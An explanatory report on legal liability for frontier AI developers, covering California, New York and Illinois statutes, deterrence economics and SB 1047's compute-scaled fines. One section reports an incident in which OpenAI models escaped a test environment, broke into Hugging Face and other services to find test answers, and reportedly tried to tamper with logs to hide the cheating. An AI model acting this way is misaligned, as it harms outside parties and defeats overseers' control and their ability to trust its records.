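# Liability for frontier AI developers: compute-scaled fines, criminal penalties for false safety claims, and the comparison with product liability

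## Frontier AI developers and the kinds of liability they face

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. As with any company, a court can fine them, order them to compensate people they have injured, order them to stop a dangerous practice, or punish them for crimes. In the United States, most of the law that applies to them applies to every business. Since 2025, however, California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes that apply only to frontier developers, and members of Congress have proposed national ones.

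Frontier AI developers may face liability for harming others by carelessly testing or releasing a model, or for making false statements about how dangerous the model is and what they did to check. Outsiders have difficulty catching false statements because the developer runs most of the tests and holds most of the results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the state's governor, warns of this gap in knowledge between companies that research their own products and the public.

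### Who counts as a frontier developer

An AI model of this kind contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets the weights, in which the developer's chips process a large body of text and other data and adjust the weights in small steps to improve the model's outputs. Further rounds usually follow, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations across all of this training.

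The training run that produces the finished model is a small part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and basic research. The estimate covers one company in one year, but it shows that the cost of "training" can vary greatly depending on how a law defines the term.

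The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the state's RAISE Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definitions. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that closely resembles both laws, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European Union's threshold for models with "systemic risk" is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations.

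In a finding at the start of the act, the California Legislature said it singled out these companies to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That requires a threshold few companies cross, and training compute seemed suitable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, set out the early case for it: among models of the same type, more training compute is associated with greater capability, compute is fairly easy to measure and verify, and the largest runs are so expensive that the threshold automatically exempts small developers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) is less favourable, because a model's capabilities are already an imperfect guide to its risk and compute is a less direct one.

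The harder objection is that training compute has become a less reliable guide to capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024. Its gains came from reinforcement learning and from using more computation to answer each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly would have fallen below the compute threshold in SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. Training compute is also awkward to count. SB 53 covers fine-tuning but doesn't specify whether a developer should include the compute it used to generate artificial training data, or count twice the work it repeated after a run crashed.

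Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore base coverage on the company rather than the model. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They reason that the list of such companies changes more slowly than the technology. State legislators have partly adopted this approach. New York first defined a large developer by compute, then switched to California's revenue test, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A Michigan bill would cover developers that put more than $5 million of compute into a model and more than $100 million into models over the previous twelve months, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

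Any test of size misses some risks. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that small specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the largest ones. A revenue test has a further weakness, as in SB 53. The act forbids every frontier developer to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalties apply only to large ones. A company with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could train a frontier model, break that rule and owe no penalty under the act. New York's penalty clause has the same gap, which a test based on spending would close.

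### Four kinds of legal exposure

A developer that behaves badly may face a civil penalty, a claim for damages, a criminal conviction or an order to stop, and one event can lead to all four.

| Exposure | Who brings the case | What they must prove | Is harm necessary? | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | A public authority; under the three state laws, the attorney general | That the developer broke a rule | No | The state |
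| Damages | The injured person or company | That the developer's carelessness, or a defect in its product, caused a loss | Yes | The injured person or company |
| Criminal conviction | A public prosecutor | The forbidden act and, for most crimes, a guilty mental state, beyond reasonable doubt | Depends on the crime | The state, if there is a fine; courts can also order repayment to victims |
| Order to stop (injunction) | A public authority, or a private party with a right to sue | A breach of the law that has happened or is about to | Often a threat of harm is enough | Nobody |

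Civil penalties are the main tool of the new state laws. In California, a large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement the law prohibits, fails to report a serious incident, or departs from its own safety framework, which is the account it must publish of how it tests for and limits catastrophic risks. The state can fine a developer for departing from its framework even if no harm results. Enforcement depends on the attorney general learning of a violation and choosing to sue. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly rule out private suits under their acts. California has no such express bar, and it lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

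Someone injured by a model must therefore rely on older law. The California and New York acts leave that law in place, adding duties without limiting existing remedies. The usual claim is negligence. At a congressional event in October, Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official, said the claimant must show that the developer owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises (Keith 2026, *Panel*). A claimant may also have a product liability claim if the AI system counts as a product and was defective or lacked proper warnings. Damages normally only compensate for the loss, but a court may add punitive damages for especially bad conduct.

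Criminal law differs in what the prosecutor must prove and in whom it can punish. A company can be fined but not imprisoned, though its officers can go to prison. An injunction raises no money, but a developer that disobeys one is in contempt of court. For a company racing its competitors, an order to halt some activity may cost more than a fine.

### Degrees of fault

The same accident can have very different legal consequences depending on what the defendant did and knew, as when a delivery firm's van with bad brakes hits a cyclist.

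Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. When a firm's vehicle injures a cyclist because its brakes failed, the firm is negligent if it forgot a brake service that a careful firm would have booked, even if nobody there suspected a problem. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. If the brakes failed because of a manufacturing flaw, their manufacturer may have to pay the cyclist however good its quality checks were.

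Recklessness means being aware of a serious and unjustified risk and taking it anyway. For example, a mechanic warns a manager that a van's brakes could fail at any moment, and the manager sends the van out to save a day. Knowledge means being aware that something is true or that a result is practically certain. If the manager has read a failed inspection report and tells a customer that the van passed, the manager has knowingly made a false statement.

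Negligence and strict liability matter mostly for damages, while recklessness and knowledge matter mostly for crimes. Criminal liability is difficult to assess for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own by operating other software. An agent may do something that would be a crime if a person did it, even though nobody at the developer intended or foresaw it. Speakers at the October event warned against automatically attributing criminal intent to the developer in such cases, but noted that recklessness is enough under some statutes. Either way, any fault would be attributed to people and companies, and Rieke said lawyers would pursue the company rather than the model.

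Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged senators to consider strict liability where AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). A claimant would not have to show what anyone at the developer knew or ought to have done, but a careful developer would be liable on the same terms as a careless one.

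### The Hugging Face incident

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 moved liability up the agenda in Congress. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, inside a test environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible and that it had deliberately run the test without its usual safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

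The known harm was to data and security. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion five days earlier, without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several service credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI later said that the models had also entered four accounts on four other services. According to Fortune (2026), Modal Labs, another technology company, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had accessed its systems too.

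Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. If he is right, crimes that require intent are hard to charge, but OpenAI could still be accused of negligence or recklessness. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* describes a September letter to Altman in which Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing to test after it had detected rogue behaviour. No court has ruled on the accusation. OpenAI replied to Hawley that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

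The new state laws do not cover the incident well. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The act counts harm as catastrophic only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or property damage exceeds $1 billion. The most likely remaining ground for requiring a report is a clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That clause might apply, because Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified that the agents had tried to interfere with logs and hide their cheating.

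Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend. Hawley argued for liability, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, notes that this position set Hawley against much of the Republican party and the White House, which prefer voluntary commitments, and that the hearing ended without agreement. Members of both parties have since cited the incident in support of their own bills. A day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. The group asked for an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but did not seek damages. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

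### A hypothetical case

The Hugging Face incident involved an accident during testing. A broken promise followed by a false statement raises different questions, which a hypothetical case illustrates more clearly than any real case so far.

A frontier developer spends $1 billion on compute for a training run and earns $20 billion a year. It promises in its safety framework to run a certain test before releasing the model. It skips the test and gains six weeks, which are worth $400 million to it. It then publishes a report saying that it ran the test.

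The numbers in the example are invented, but their scale is realistic. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in one quarter. Nobody in the example has been hurt, so there is no claim for damages yet, but the attorney general of California could immediately seek civil penalties for the departure from the framework and for the false report. The example leaves open who knew what. An engineer may have ticked the wrong box, or the chief executive may have signed the report knowing that the test never took place.

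## How large a penalty must be to deter

A penalty deters a company from breaking a rule if the company would, on average, lose more than it gained by doing so. Jeremy Bentham reasoned about punishment this way in 1789, and Becker (1968) made this reasoning a branch of economics. Becker suggested that a theory of crime needs no special account of criminals' psychology and can treat offenders as people who weigh costs against gains. That assumption is debatable for individuals such as pickpockets but seems more reasonable for a company with a finance department.

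### The deterrence condition

Suppose that breaking a rule is worth G to a company, that the state has a chance p of catching and punishing it, and that the fine is F. The expected fine is p × F, the average the company would pay per breach if it took the same gamble many times. The fine deters only if

p × F > G, which means that F > G ÷ p.

The developer in the hypothetical case gains $400 million by skipping its safety test. If it has a 25% chance of being punished, the fine must exceed $400 million ÷ 0.25, or $1.6 billion, to deter it. A fine equal to the $1 billion it spent on compute for the training run would be too small, because the expected fine would be $250 million and the developer would still come out $150 million ahead on average.

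| Chance of punishment | The fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $400 million |
| 50% | $800 million |
| 25% | $1.6 billion |
| 10% | $4 billion |
| 5% | $8 billion |

Nobody knows the real chance of punishment for skipping a test. It may be low because developers run most of the tests themselves, although an employee could report the breach. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) point out in *law, public enforcement of* that behaviour depends on the chance of punishment that offenders perceive, which can differ from the true one. Hiring more investigators therefore deters developers only if they notice the change.

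The condition also assumes that the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome. A smaller fine would deter managers who especially fear a large loss. The possibility of settling raises the necessary fine, because companies settle when they expect to do better than at trial.

Court mistakes also weaken deterrence, whether they clear the guilty or fine the innocent. Suppose 25% is only the chance of an investigation, after which a court clears a guilty developer 10% of the time and fines an innocent one 5% of the time. The developer then has a 22.5% chance of a fine if it skips the test and a 1.25% chance if it runs it. Only the difference of 21.25 percentage points gives it a reason to run the test, so the fine must rise to about $1.9 billion.

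If the state can choose p as well as F, it can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining each of them more. Becker concluded that the best fine is the highest possible one. But if skipping a test already brings the maximum fine, the law has no further penalty for lying about it. Economists call the extra penalty for a worse act marginal deterrence, and it matters a good deal here because a lie lowers the chance of punishment.

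Suppose a developer gains $400 million by skipping a test, and the fine for skipping it is $500 million. If the developer admits the breach in its report, it is certain to be fined and loses $100 million overall. If lying reduces its chance of punishment to 25%, the expected fine is $125 million and its expected net gain is $275 million. To make lying more costly than admitting the breach, the combined fine for skipping the test and lying must exceed $500 million ÷ 0.25, or $2 billion. Polinsky and Shavell give the same formula for offenders who understate their wealth to avoid a fine, dividing the fine for the offence by the chance of an audit.

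### Fines based on gain and fines based on harm

A fine above G ÷ p is meant to stop the breach altogether. The usual formula in economics instead sets the fine at H ÷ p, where H is the harm the breach does or, for a risky act, the possible harm multiplied by its probability. The company then breaks the rule only when it gains more than others lose, which economists count as a good result because society is better off overall.

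The two formulas can produce very different fines. If skipping the test adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident costing $100 billion, the expected harm is $100 million and the harm-based fine is $400 million. The developer would skip the test, and by this reasoning it should. If the added chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm is $1 billion, the fine is $4 billion, and the developer would run the test. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about this probability.

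Courts' mistakes are still a strong reason to base penalties on harm rather than gain, as Polinsky and Shavell (1993) argue in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*. Suppose an act brings a gain of $1,000 and the court estimates the gain at $950. A penalty equal to the estimate leaves the offender $50 better off, whether the victim lost $2,000 or $200,000. Errors matter much less to a penalty based on harm when the harm is far greater than the gain, because even a bad estimate of the harm usually exceeds the gain.

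In one calculated example, a million people have possible gains and harms ranging from $1 to $100. When the court's estimates of both are off by at most $1, penalties based on gain reduce total welfare by 32% from the ideal, while penalties based on harm reduce it by less than 1%. When errors about harm rise to as much as $25, the losses are 35% for gain-based penalties and 4% for harm-based ones. These figures come from an invented population and assume that the gain-based penalty exactly equals the estimated gain. A legislature can deal with much of the problem by setting the fine well above the estimate.

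A penalty is better based on harm where a court can measure the harm and the activity is sometimes worth the harm it does to others, and on the offender's gain where the law wants nobody to commit the act at all. *Reflections on Optimal Punishment* (Friedman, 1981) shows that "punishment equal to damage" and "enough punishment to deter" are both special cases of a more general rule, under which the right punishment also depends on what it costs to prevent one more crime.

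A false safety claim seems to be an act that the law should simply stop, since lying about a test has no obvious benefit to society. Much of the $400 million may also be revenue that the developer took from competitors by releasing six weeks early, which would not be a gain to society that could offset the harm. A court could probably estimate the value of six weeks' sales from the company's accounts more easily than the probability of a catastrophe. If the breach does cause a large and measurable loss, a fine based on gain could be far too small, so a statute could reasonably base the fine on the gain or the loss, whichever is higher.

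### The judgment-proof problem

All of this assumes that the company can pay. A company that cannot pay the full amount it owes for harm is judgment-proof, as Shavell (1986) uses the term in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything he has.

A developer with $40 billion in assets that might cause $100 billion of harm therefore weighs only 40% of the harm. It has no more reason to prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe than a $40 billion one. If victims would sue successfully only half the time, the share it weighs falls to 20%. The share may be even lower, because much of an AI company's value lies in expected future profits, which a catastrophe could destroy just as the victims' claims arrived.

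The problem affects strict liability more than negligence. Suppose this developer has a 1% chance of causing the $100 billion accident and could halve that chance by spending $300 million on safety. The spending is worthwhile for society because it reduces expected harm by $500 million.

Under strict liability, the precaution costs $300 million and reduces the developer's expected payment from $400 million to $200 million, so the developer doesn't take it. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing, so the same precaution saves it the full $400 million. The developer therefore takes the precaution, and would do so as long as its assets exceeded $30 billion.

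This is a real argument against relying on strict liability for the largest risks, though it assumes that courts can recognise reasonable care. Under a negligence rule, however, a developer that takes reasonable care doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has little reason to build fewer risky models or to forgo a dangerous project. Strict liability gives it that reason, up to the limit of its assets.

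Shavell discusses several remedies, including compulsory insurance, minimum assets and making a parent company pay for its subsidiary. Another is to penalise the dangerous act before anyone is hurt. Polinsky and Shavell compare fining a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with fining it after the tank bursts. The earlier fine can be much smaller because it only has to reflect the expected harm. In the example above, a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage is an expected harm of $1 billion. Dividing by a 25% chance of punishment raises the fine to $4 billion, which a developer with $40 billion can pay. To set this fine, however, someone has to estimate the probability of the damage.

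### Liability after harm and regulation before it

Lawmakers can make developers pay for accidents or tell them in advance what to do. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) identifies four considerations in choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, but that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

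The best argument for liability in frontier AI is that developers know their models better than any agency does, and liability lets them decide which precautions are worth taking. But a regulator may know things they don't, such as what intelligence agencies have learned about attackers. The new state laws compromise by holding each developer to a safety framework it wrote itself. This uses the developer's knowledge, but it also lets the developer choose how demanding its promises are.

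Developers' limited ability to pay is a reason to prefer regulation to liability, but only for the largest harms. A leading developer could probably pay for a $1 billion accident, but it could not pay for one that cost hundreds of billions, so the threat of a lawsuit would do much less to prevent an accident that large.

Another argument for regulation is that developers can escape lawsuits for harm they cause. Hugging Face could not name the intruder when it announced the July break-in, and a developer less forthcoming than OpenAI might have stayed silent. Victims would struggle to trace a cyberattack to a particular model if the attacker had used several, or to prove that a missing safeguard would have prevented it.

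It is harder to say whether liability or regulation costs less to run. Liability costs little until something goes wrong, whereas an agency must pay its inspectors every year. But there are only a few frontier developers, so inspecting them need not be expensive. A lawsuit over a novel AI accident, meanwhile, might take years and require many expert witnesses. On balance, the four considerations seem to favour regulation for catastrophic risks and liability for smaller, traceable harms.

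Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using both liability and regulation for the same risk is usually best. In the model, the regulator can't tell how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set the standard lower than it would without liability. But if companies have too few assets or rarely face lawsuits, liability adds nothing, and the regulator has to rely on the standard alone.

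Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that regulation should sometimes replace liability. When courts make mistakes, companies can't predict what they will owe, and some give up useful projects. Safety standards set in advance reduce that uncertainty, and in some situations a company that meets them should be free of liability altogether. This argument is strongest when an innovation benefits society much more than it benefits the innovator, as developers often say of AI. It is weaker if the standards are poor or the developers wrote them. California and New York have not adopted this approach so far, since their acts leave other legal claims in place.

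### Personal and criminal sanctions

Fines cost society little because they only transfer money, while prison is expensive to run and harms the prisoner. Polinsky and Shavell therefore recommend fining offenders up to their full wealth before using prison, and adding prison only if it prevents enough harm to justify its cost. If a company can't pay a large enough fine, its officers can still go to prison, and Shavell lists criminal liability among the remedies for this "judgment-proof" problem.

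The threat of prison can help deter misconduct even when the company could pay any fine. A company controls its employees mainly through money, by withholding a bonus or dismissing them. An executive with $50 million who causes a $2 billion fine could repay at most 2.5% of it. If releasing a model early would greatly advance his career, the threat of dismissal may not be enough to stop him.

Fining the executive personally may not help either, since the company could agree to cover the fine where the law allows it. The company can't serve a prison sentence for the executive, but prison makes a wrongful conviction much more serious, and the risk of one might drive careful people out of safety jobs. This is one reason to reserve prison for people who were at fault, as criminal law usually does.

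Punishing individuals cannot replace punishing the company. Coffee (2022) argues that executives can be deterred but that senior ones are much harder to identify and prosecute than companies. At a large developer, one team may have run the tests, another written the report and a third approved the release, so that no single person both knew a test was missing and signed the false statement.

### Fines that discourage self-policing

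A company that looks for wrongdoing by its staff will find more of it, and the findings can be used as evidence against the company. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares the traditional rule of strict corporate liability for employees' wrongdoing with newer rules that reduce the penalty for companies that run compliance programmes or report what they find.

Under the traditional rule, an internal audit that prevents breaches can raise a company's expected fine. Suppose that in any year there is a 10% chance that a team at the developer secretly skips a required test. The fine is $2 billion and the chance of punishment is 25%, so the company's expected fine is $50 million a year. An audit would halve the chance of a skipped test to 5%, but its records would raise the chance of punishment to 75%. The expected fine would then be $75 million, so the company would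 be better off without the audit.

A larger fine makes this worse, because it raises the cost of every breach that the audit uncovers. The solution is to reduce the fine for companies that investigate themselves and report what they find. If their fine is $600 million, the expected fine with the audit falls to $22.5 million a year and the audit pays for itself. A deliberate breach still loses money, because a 75% chance of a $600 million fine costs $450 million on average, more than the $400 million gain.

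The discount must not be too large. Arlen and Kraakman would leave substantial "residual" liability, equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. This is the ordinary harm-based fine, but self-policing raises the probability of detection, so a smaller fine deters equally well.

Such discounts may not work well in practice. *Organizational Misconduct* argues that courts and agencies can't tell effective compliance programmes from cosmetic ones, so companies adopt cosmetic programmes that reduce their liability without reducing misconduct. Coffee adds that companies rarely report themselves despite legal incentives, and that they receive generous credit for compliance plans that failed.

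For frontier AI, this suggests rewarding a developer for disclosing a specific breach, which an outsider can check, rather than for having a safety team or a long safety framework. Prompt disclosure also leaves time to fix the breach. If the developer in the hypothetical case reported the missing test within days, it could still run the test and withdraw the model if the model failed.

### Certainty and severity

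In the deterrence condition, the chance of punishment and the size of the fine are interchangeable. A 25% chance of a $2 billion fine and a 50% chance of a $1 billion fine both cost $500 million on average. But research on ordinary crime has generally found that a greater chance of arrest deters people more than a longer sentence does.

One possible explanation, from Polinsky and Shavell, is that the first years in prison may be the worst, because of stigma and shock, and that offenders often give little weight to years far in the future. If so, doubling a sentence much less than doubles its deterrent effect. This probably applies to executives too, since even a short sentence could end a career.

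The finding applies less clearly to companies. A fine twice as large costs shareholders twice as much, and a company can employ people to calculate the expected cost. In principle, severe penalties should therefore deter companies more than individuals, at least up to the amount a company can pay. According to Coffee, however, corporate fines seldom affect share prices, even when they set records, and companies can absorb them as a cost of doing business. The fines may just have been too small, or investors may have already expected them. Coffee's evidence doesn't show whether more frequent punishment would have worked better.

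Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, give a better reason to emphasise certainty. Drawing on empirical psychology, they argue that besides imposing formal penalties, the law deters employees partly by expressing social condemnation and shaping what they regard as acceptable. Both effects depend on the government reliably detecting misconduct. If employees see colleagues skip tests year after year without consequences, the threat of a very large fine may do little to persuade them that the tests matter.

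Whistleblower protection, outside audits and incident reporting could raise the chance of detection. In the hypothetical case, raising it from 25% to 50% would halve the necessary fine to $800 million. But if the law caps the fine below $400 million, the developer profits from skipping the test even when it is certain to be caught.

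## Fines set as a percentage of computing cost

A fixed fine that would ruin a small company may mean little to a large one. Lawmakers can instead tie the fine to an amount that grows with the company or the project. In late August 2024, the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which tied fines to the cost of the computing used to train a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, so no court applied the formula. New York legislators proposed a similar fine the following spring but soon replaced it with fixed amounts.

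### The fine clause in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety protocol, assess whether the model could cause "critical harm" (such as mass casualties, or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage), and keep the model out of use if the risk was unreasonable.

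If a developer broke these rules, the attorney general could have sought a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for any later violation. The clause based that cost on "average market prices of cloud compute at the time of training", regardless of what the developer had paid. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalty was therefore about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

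The bill also covered some models made by fine-tuning an existing one, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The clause doesn't make clear whether the fine would then depend on the cost of the fine-tuning alone or of the original training run as well. The maximum fine for a first violation would be about $1 million under the first reading and at least ten times that under the second.

The percentage fine applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The clause set no minimum level of harm. Publishing a protocol a month late would rarely have met these conditions, so most paperwork failures carried no percentage fine.

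An event like the Hugging Face break-in might have met the condition, because a court could treat unauthorised access to datasets as misappropriation of property. But the attorney general would first have had to prove that the developer had violated the bill. Most of the bill's duties concerned critical harm, and it is much harder to prove that a developer carelessly risked mass casualties than that its model entered someone else's system.

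By August, the Legislature had amended SB 1047 so that the percentage fine required harm or an imminent threat. The attorney general could also have sought an injunction, damages, punitive damages and legal costs, and the final text did not put that condition on these remedies. In the June version, the condition applied to injunctions and damages but not to the fine, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024).

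### The break-even gain

If k is the percentage and C is the compute cost, the largest possible fine is k × C. With G as the gain and p as the chance of punishment, as before, the deterrence condition becomes

G < p × k × C.

The developer in the hypothetical case spent $1 billion on compute, so it would owe at most $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. With a 25% chance of punishment, the expected fine for a first violation is at most $25 million, which would deter the developer only from violations worth less than that. Skipping the test is worth $400 million, 16 times as much, because it lets the developer start selling six weeks earlier. Those sales bring in about $9.5 million a day, so the expected fine would cancel out less than three days of them.

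| Chance of punishment | Largest gain deterred, first violation (10%) | Largest gain deterred, later violation (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 million | $300 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $150 million |
| 25% | $25 million | $75 million |
| 10% | $10 million | $30 million |

Better enforcement alone would not solve this, because a developer certain to pay the full 30% would still keep $100 million of its gain. At a 25% chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed 160% of the compute cost to deter the developer from skipping the test. The 10% rate would be enough at those odds only if the training run had cost more than $16 billion.

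The harm condition lowers these figures further. Nobody has been hurt in the hypothetical case, so the attorney general would have to persuade a court that releasing the untested model posed an imminent threat to public safety. Suppose the state has a 25% chance of discovering the missing test and courts would find an imminent threat in 40% of such cases. The developer's chance of a fine is then 10%, and the break-even gain for a first violation falls to $10 million.

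A court might treat the skipped test and the false report as two violations, particularly because the bill required a senior officer to sign a yearly compliance statement. The bill did not define a "subsequent" violation, so it is unclear whether a second violation in the same episode would count. If it did, and if both violations met the harm condition, the maximum fines would total $400 million, which equals the gain. The expected fine would therefore be less than the gain unless punishment were certain.

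An injunction might have worried this developer more than a fine. If a court ordered it to withdraw the model two weeks after release and run the missing test, the developer would lose about two-thirds of its head start, worth about $267 million, which is more than the largest fine for a first violation. But the state would need to learn of the missing test almost immediately, and the developer's false report would make that unlikely.

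### New York's first version

The original text of New York's RAISE Act, *A. 6453*, used lower percentages and a broader base. It would have let the attorney general seek up to 5% of the total compute cost of all the developer's frontier models for a first violation, and up to 15% for a later one, without having to show harm or an imminent threat.

| | SB 1047, final text | RAISE Act, original text |
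|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a first violation | 10% | 5% |
| Maximum for a later violation | 30% | 15% |
| Training that counts | The model involved in the violation | All the developer's frontier models |
| Price | Average cloud price at the time of training | Average US cloud price at the start of training |
| Who calculates the cost | The fine clause does not specify | The developer, in a yearly report |
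| Harm or imminent threat | Required | Not required |

The two formulas give the same maximum for a developer with two equally expensive frontier models. With more models, New York's gives a higher one. If the hypothetical developer had trained five models at $1 billion each, New York's maximum fine would have been $250 million for a first violation and $750 million for a later one. At a 25% chance of punishment, even the larger fine would cost the developer only $187.5 million on average, less than half of its gain. Deterring a repeat violation would require a chance of punishment above 53%.

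Counting all the models has another advantage. A developer often builds one model on work it did for another, and New York's formula made it unnecessary to decide which model a particular piece of training belonged to. A developer would also have faced the same maximum fine whether it broke the rules with its cheapest frontier model or its most expensive one.

New York legislators soon dropped the percentages. The Assembly sent the bill to committee on 5 March 2025 and amended it on 16 May, according to Open States, a website that tracks state legislation. The amended Senate version, S. 6953-A, instead set fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, according to the New York State Senate's text. SB 1047's percentages would have produced the same amounts for a $100 million training run, the cheapest that the California bill covered. The New York maximums did not rise with the cost of the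 run, as SB 1047's would have.

### Putting a price on a training run

New York kept its definition of compute cost after it dropped percentage-based fines, because the definition still determined which models the law covered. The original text defined compute cost as a developer's cost for the computing used to train a model, calculated from average market prices of cloud computing in the United States at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training". The amended version specified average published prices.

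Using cloud prices prevents a company that owns its data centres from lowering its maximum fine by reporting a very low internal cost. Two developers that use the same amount of computing face the same maximum fine, whether they rent their chips or own them.

Other methods give different figures. Epoch AI has estimated training costs from the energy used and the hardware's loss in value during the run, which is closer to what an owner spends. A cloud price also includes the provider's profit. Large customers can negotiate discounts from the published cloud rates, so the word "published" in New York's amended definition probably raised the figure.

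A further difficulty is that laws measure training in operations, but cloud companies charge for the use of a chip by the hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert one into the other as follows:

cost = operations ÷ (the chip's peak operations per second × the share of that peak actually achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Their main calculation uses an Nvidia chip, the H800, with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. They assume that developers achieve between 15% and 35% of the peak in most kinds of training and pay between $1.50 and $3 an hour for each chip. A run of 10^26 operations would then cost between about $120 million under the most favourable assumptions and $560 million under the least favourable. The maximum fine for a first violation under SB 1047 would be between $12 million and $56 million. A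 developer is unlikely to have the best or worst values for both chip performance and price, and its own records would narrow the range. At 25% of the peak and $2 an hour, the $1 billion run in the hypothetical case would involve about 4.5 × 10^26 operations.

The computing cost also depends on how the developer trained the model. Denain and Wu note that chips achieve less of their peak speed during reinforcement learning, so each operation costs more. In their calculation, training with less precise numbers raises a chip's peak speed by about half, which would cut the cost per operation by around a third if nothing else changed. A court that based fines on the cost of chip-hours would therefore fine an inefficient developer more than an efficient one for the same amount of training.

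The Legislature could have avoided some of these arguments by setting a price per operation or per chip-hour each year. A state agency could have published the rate, and the court would then have needed only the developer's training logs. SB 1047's fine clause did not provide for this.

### Why lawmakers might choose compute cost

The link between compute and capability is a better reason to use compute in deciding which models a law covers than in setting the size of a fine. Under a percentage fine, the maximum penalty for a model with $2 billion in computing costs is ten times that for a model with $200 million, but nothing in the relationship between compute and capability suggests that the larger model is ten times as dangerous. Both might be able to help someone make the same weapon. The Assembly committee acknowledged that models just above the 10^26 threshold might be harmless, and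 that a model trained with a tenth of that compute might one day be dangerous.

Timing is a more convincing reason to base fines on compute cost instead of revenue. A new company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars of investors' money on a model before it has any customers. A fine based on revenue would then be close to zero, but the company's compute cost would already be large. The company will also have spent most of the training money by the time it releases the model, so it can't reduce the fine by delaying sales or giving the model away.

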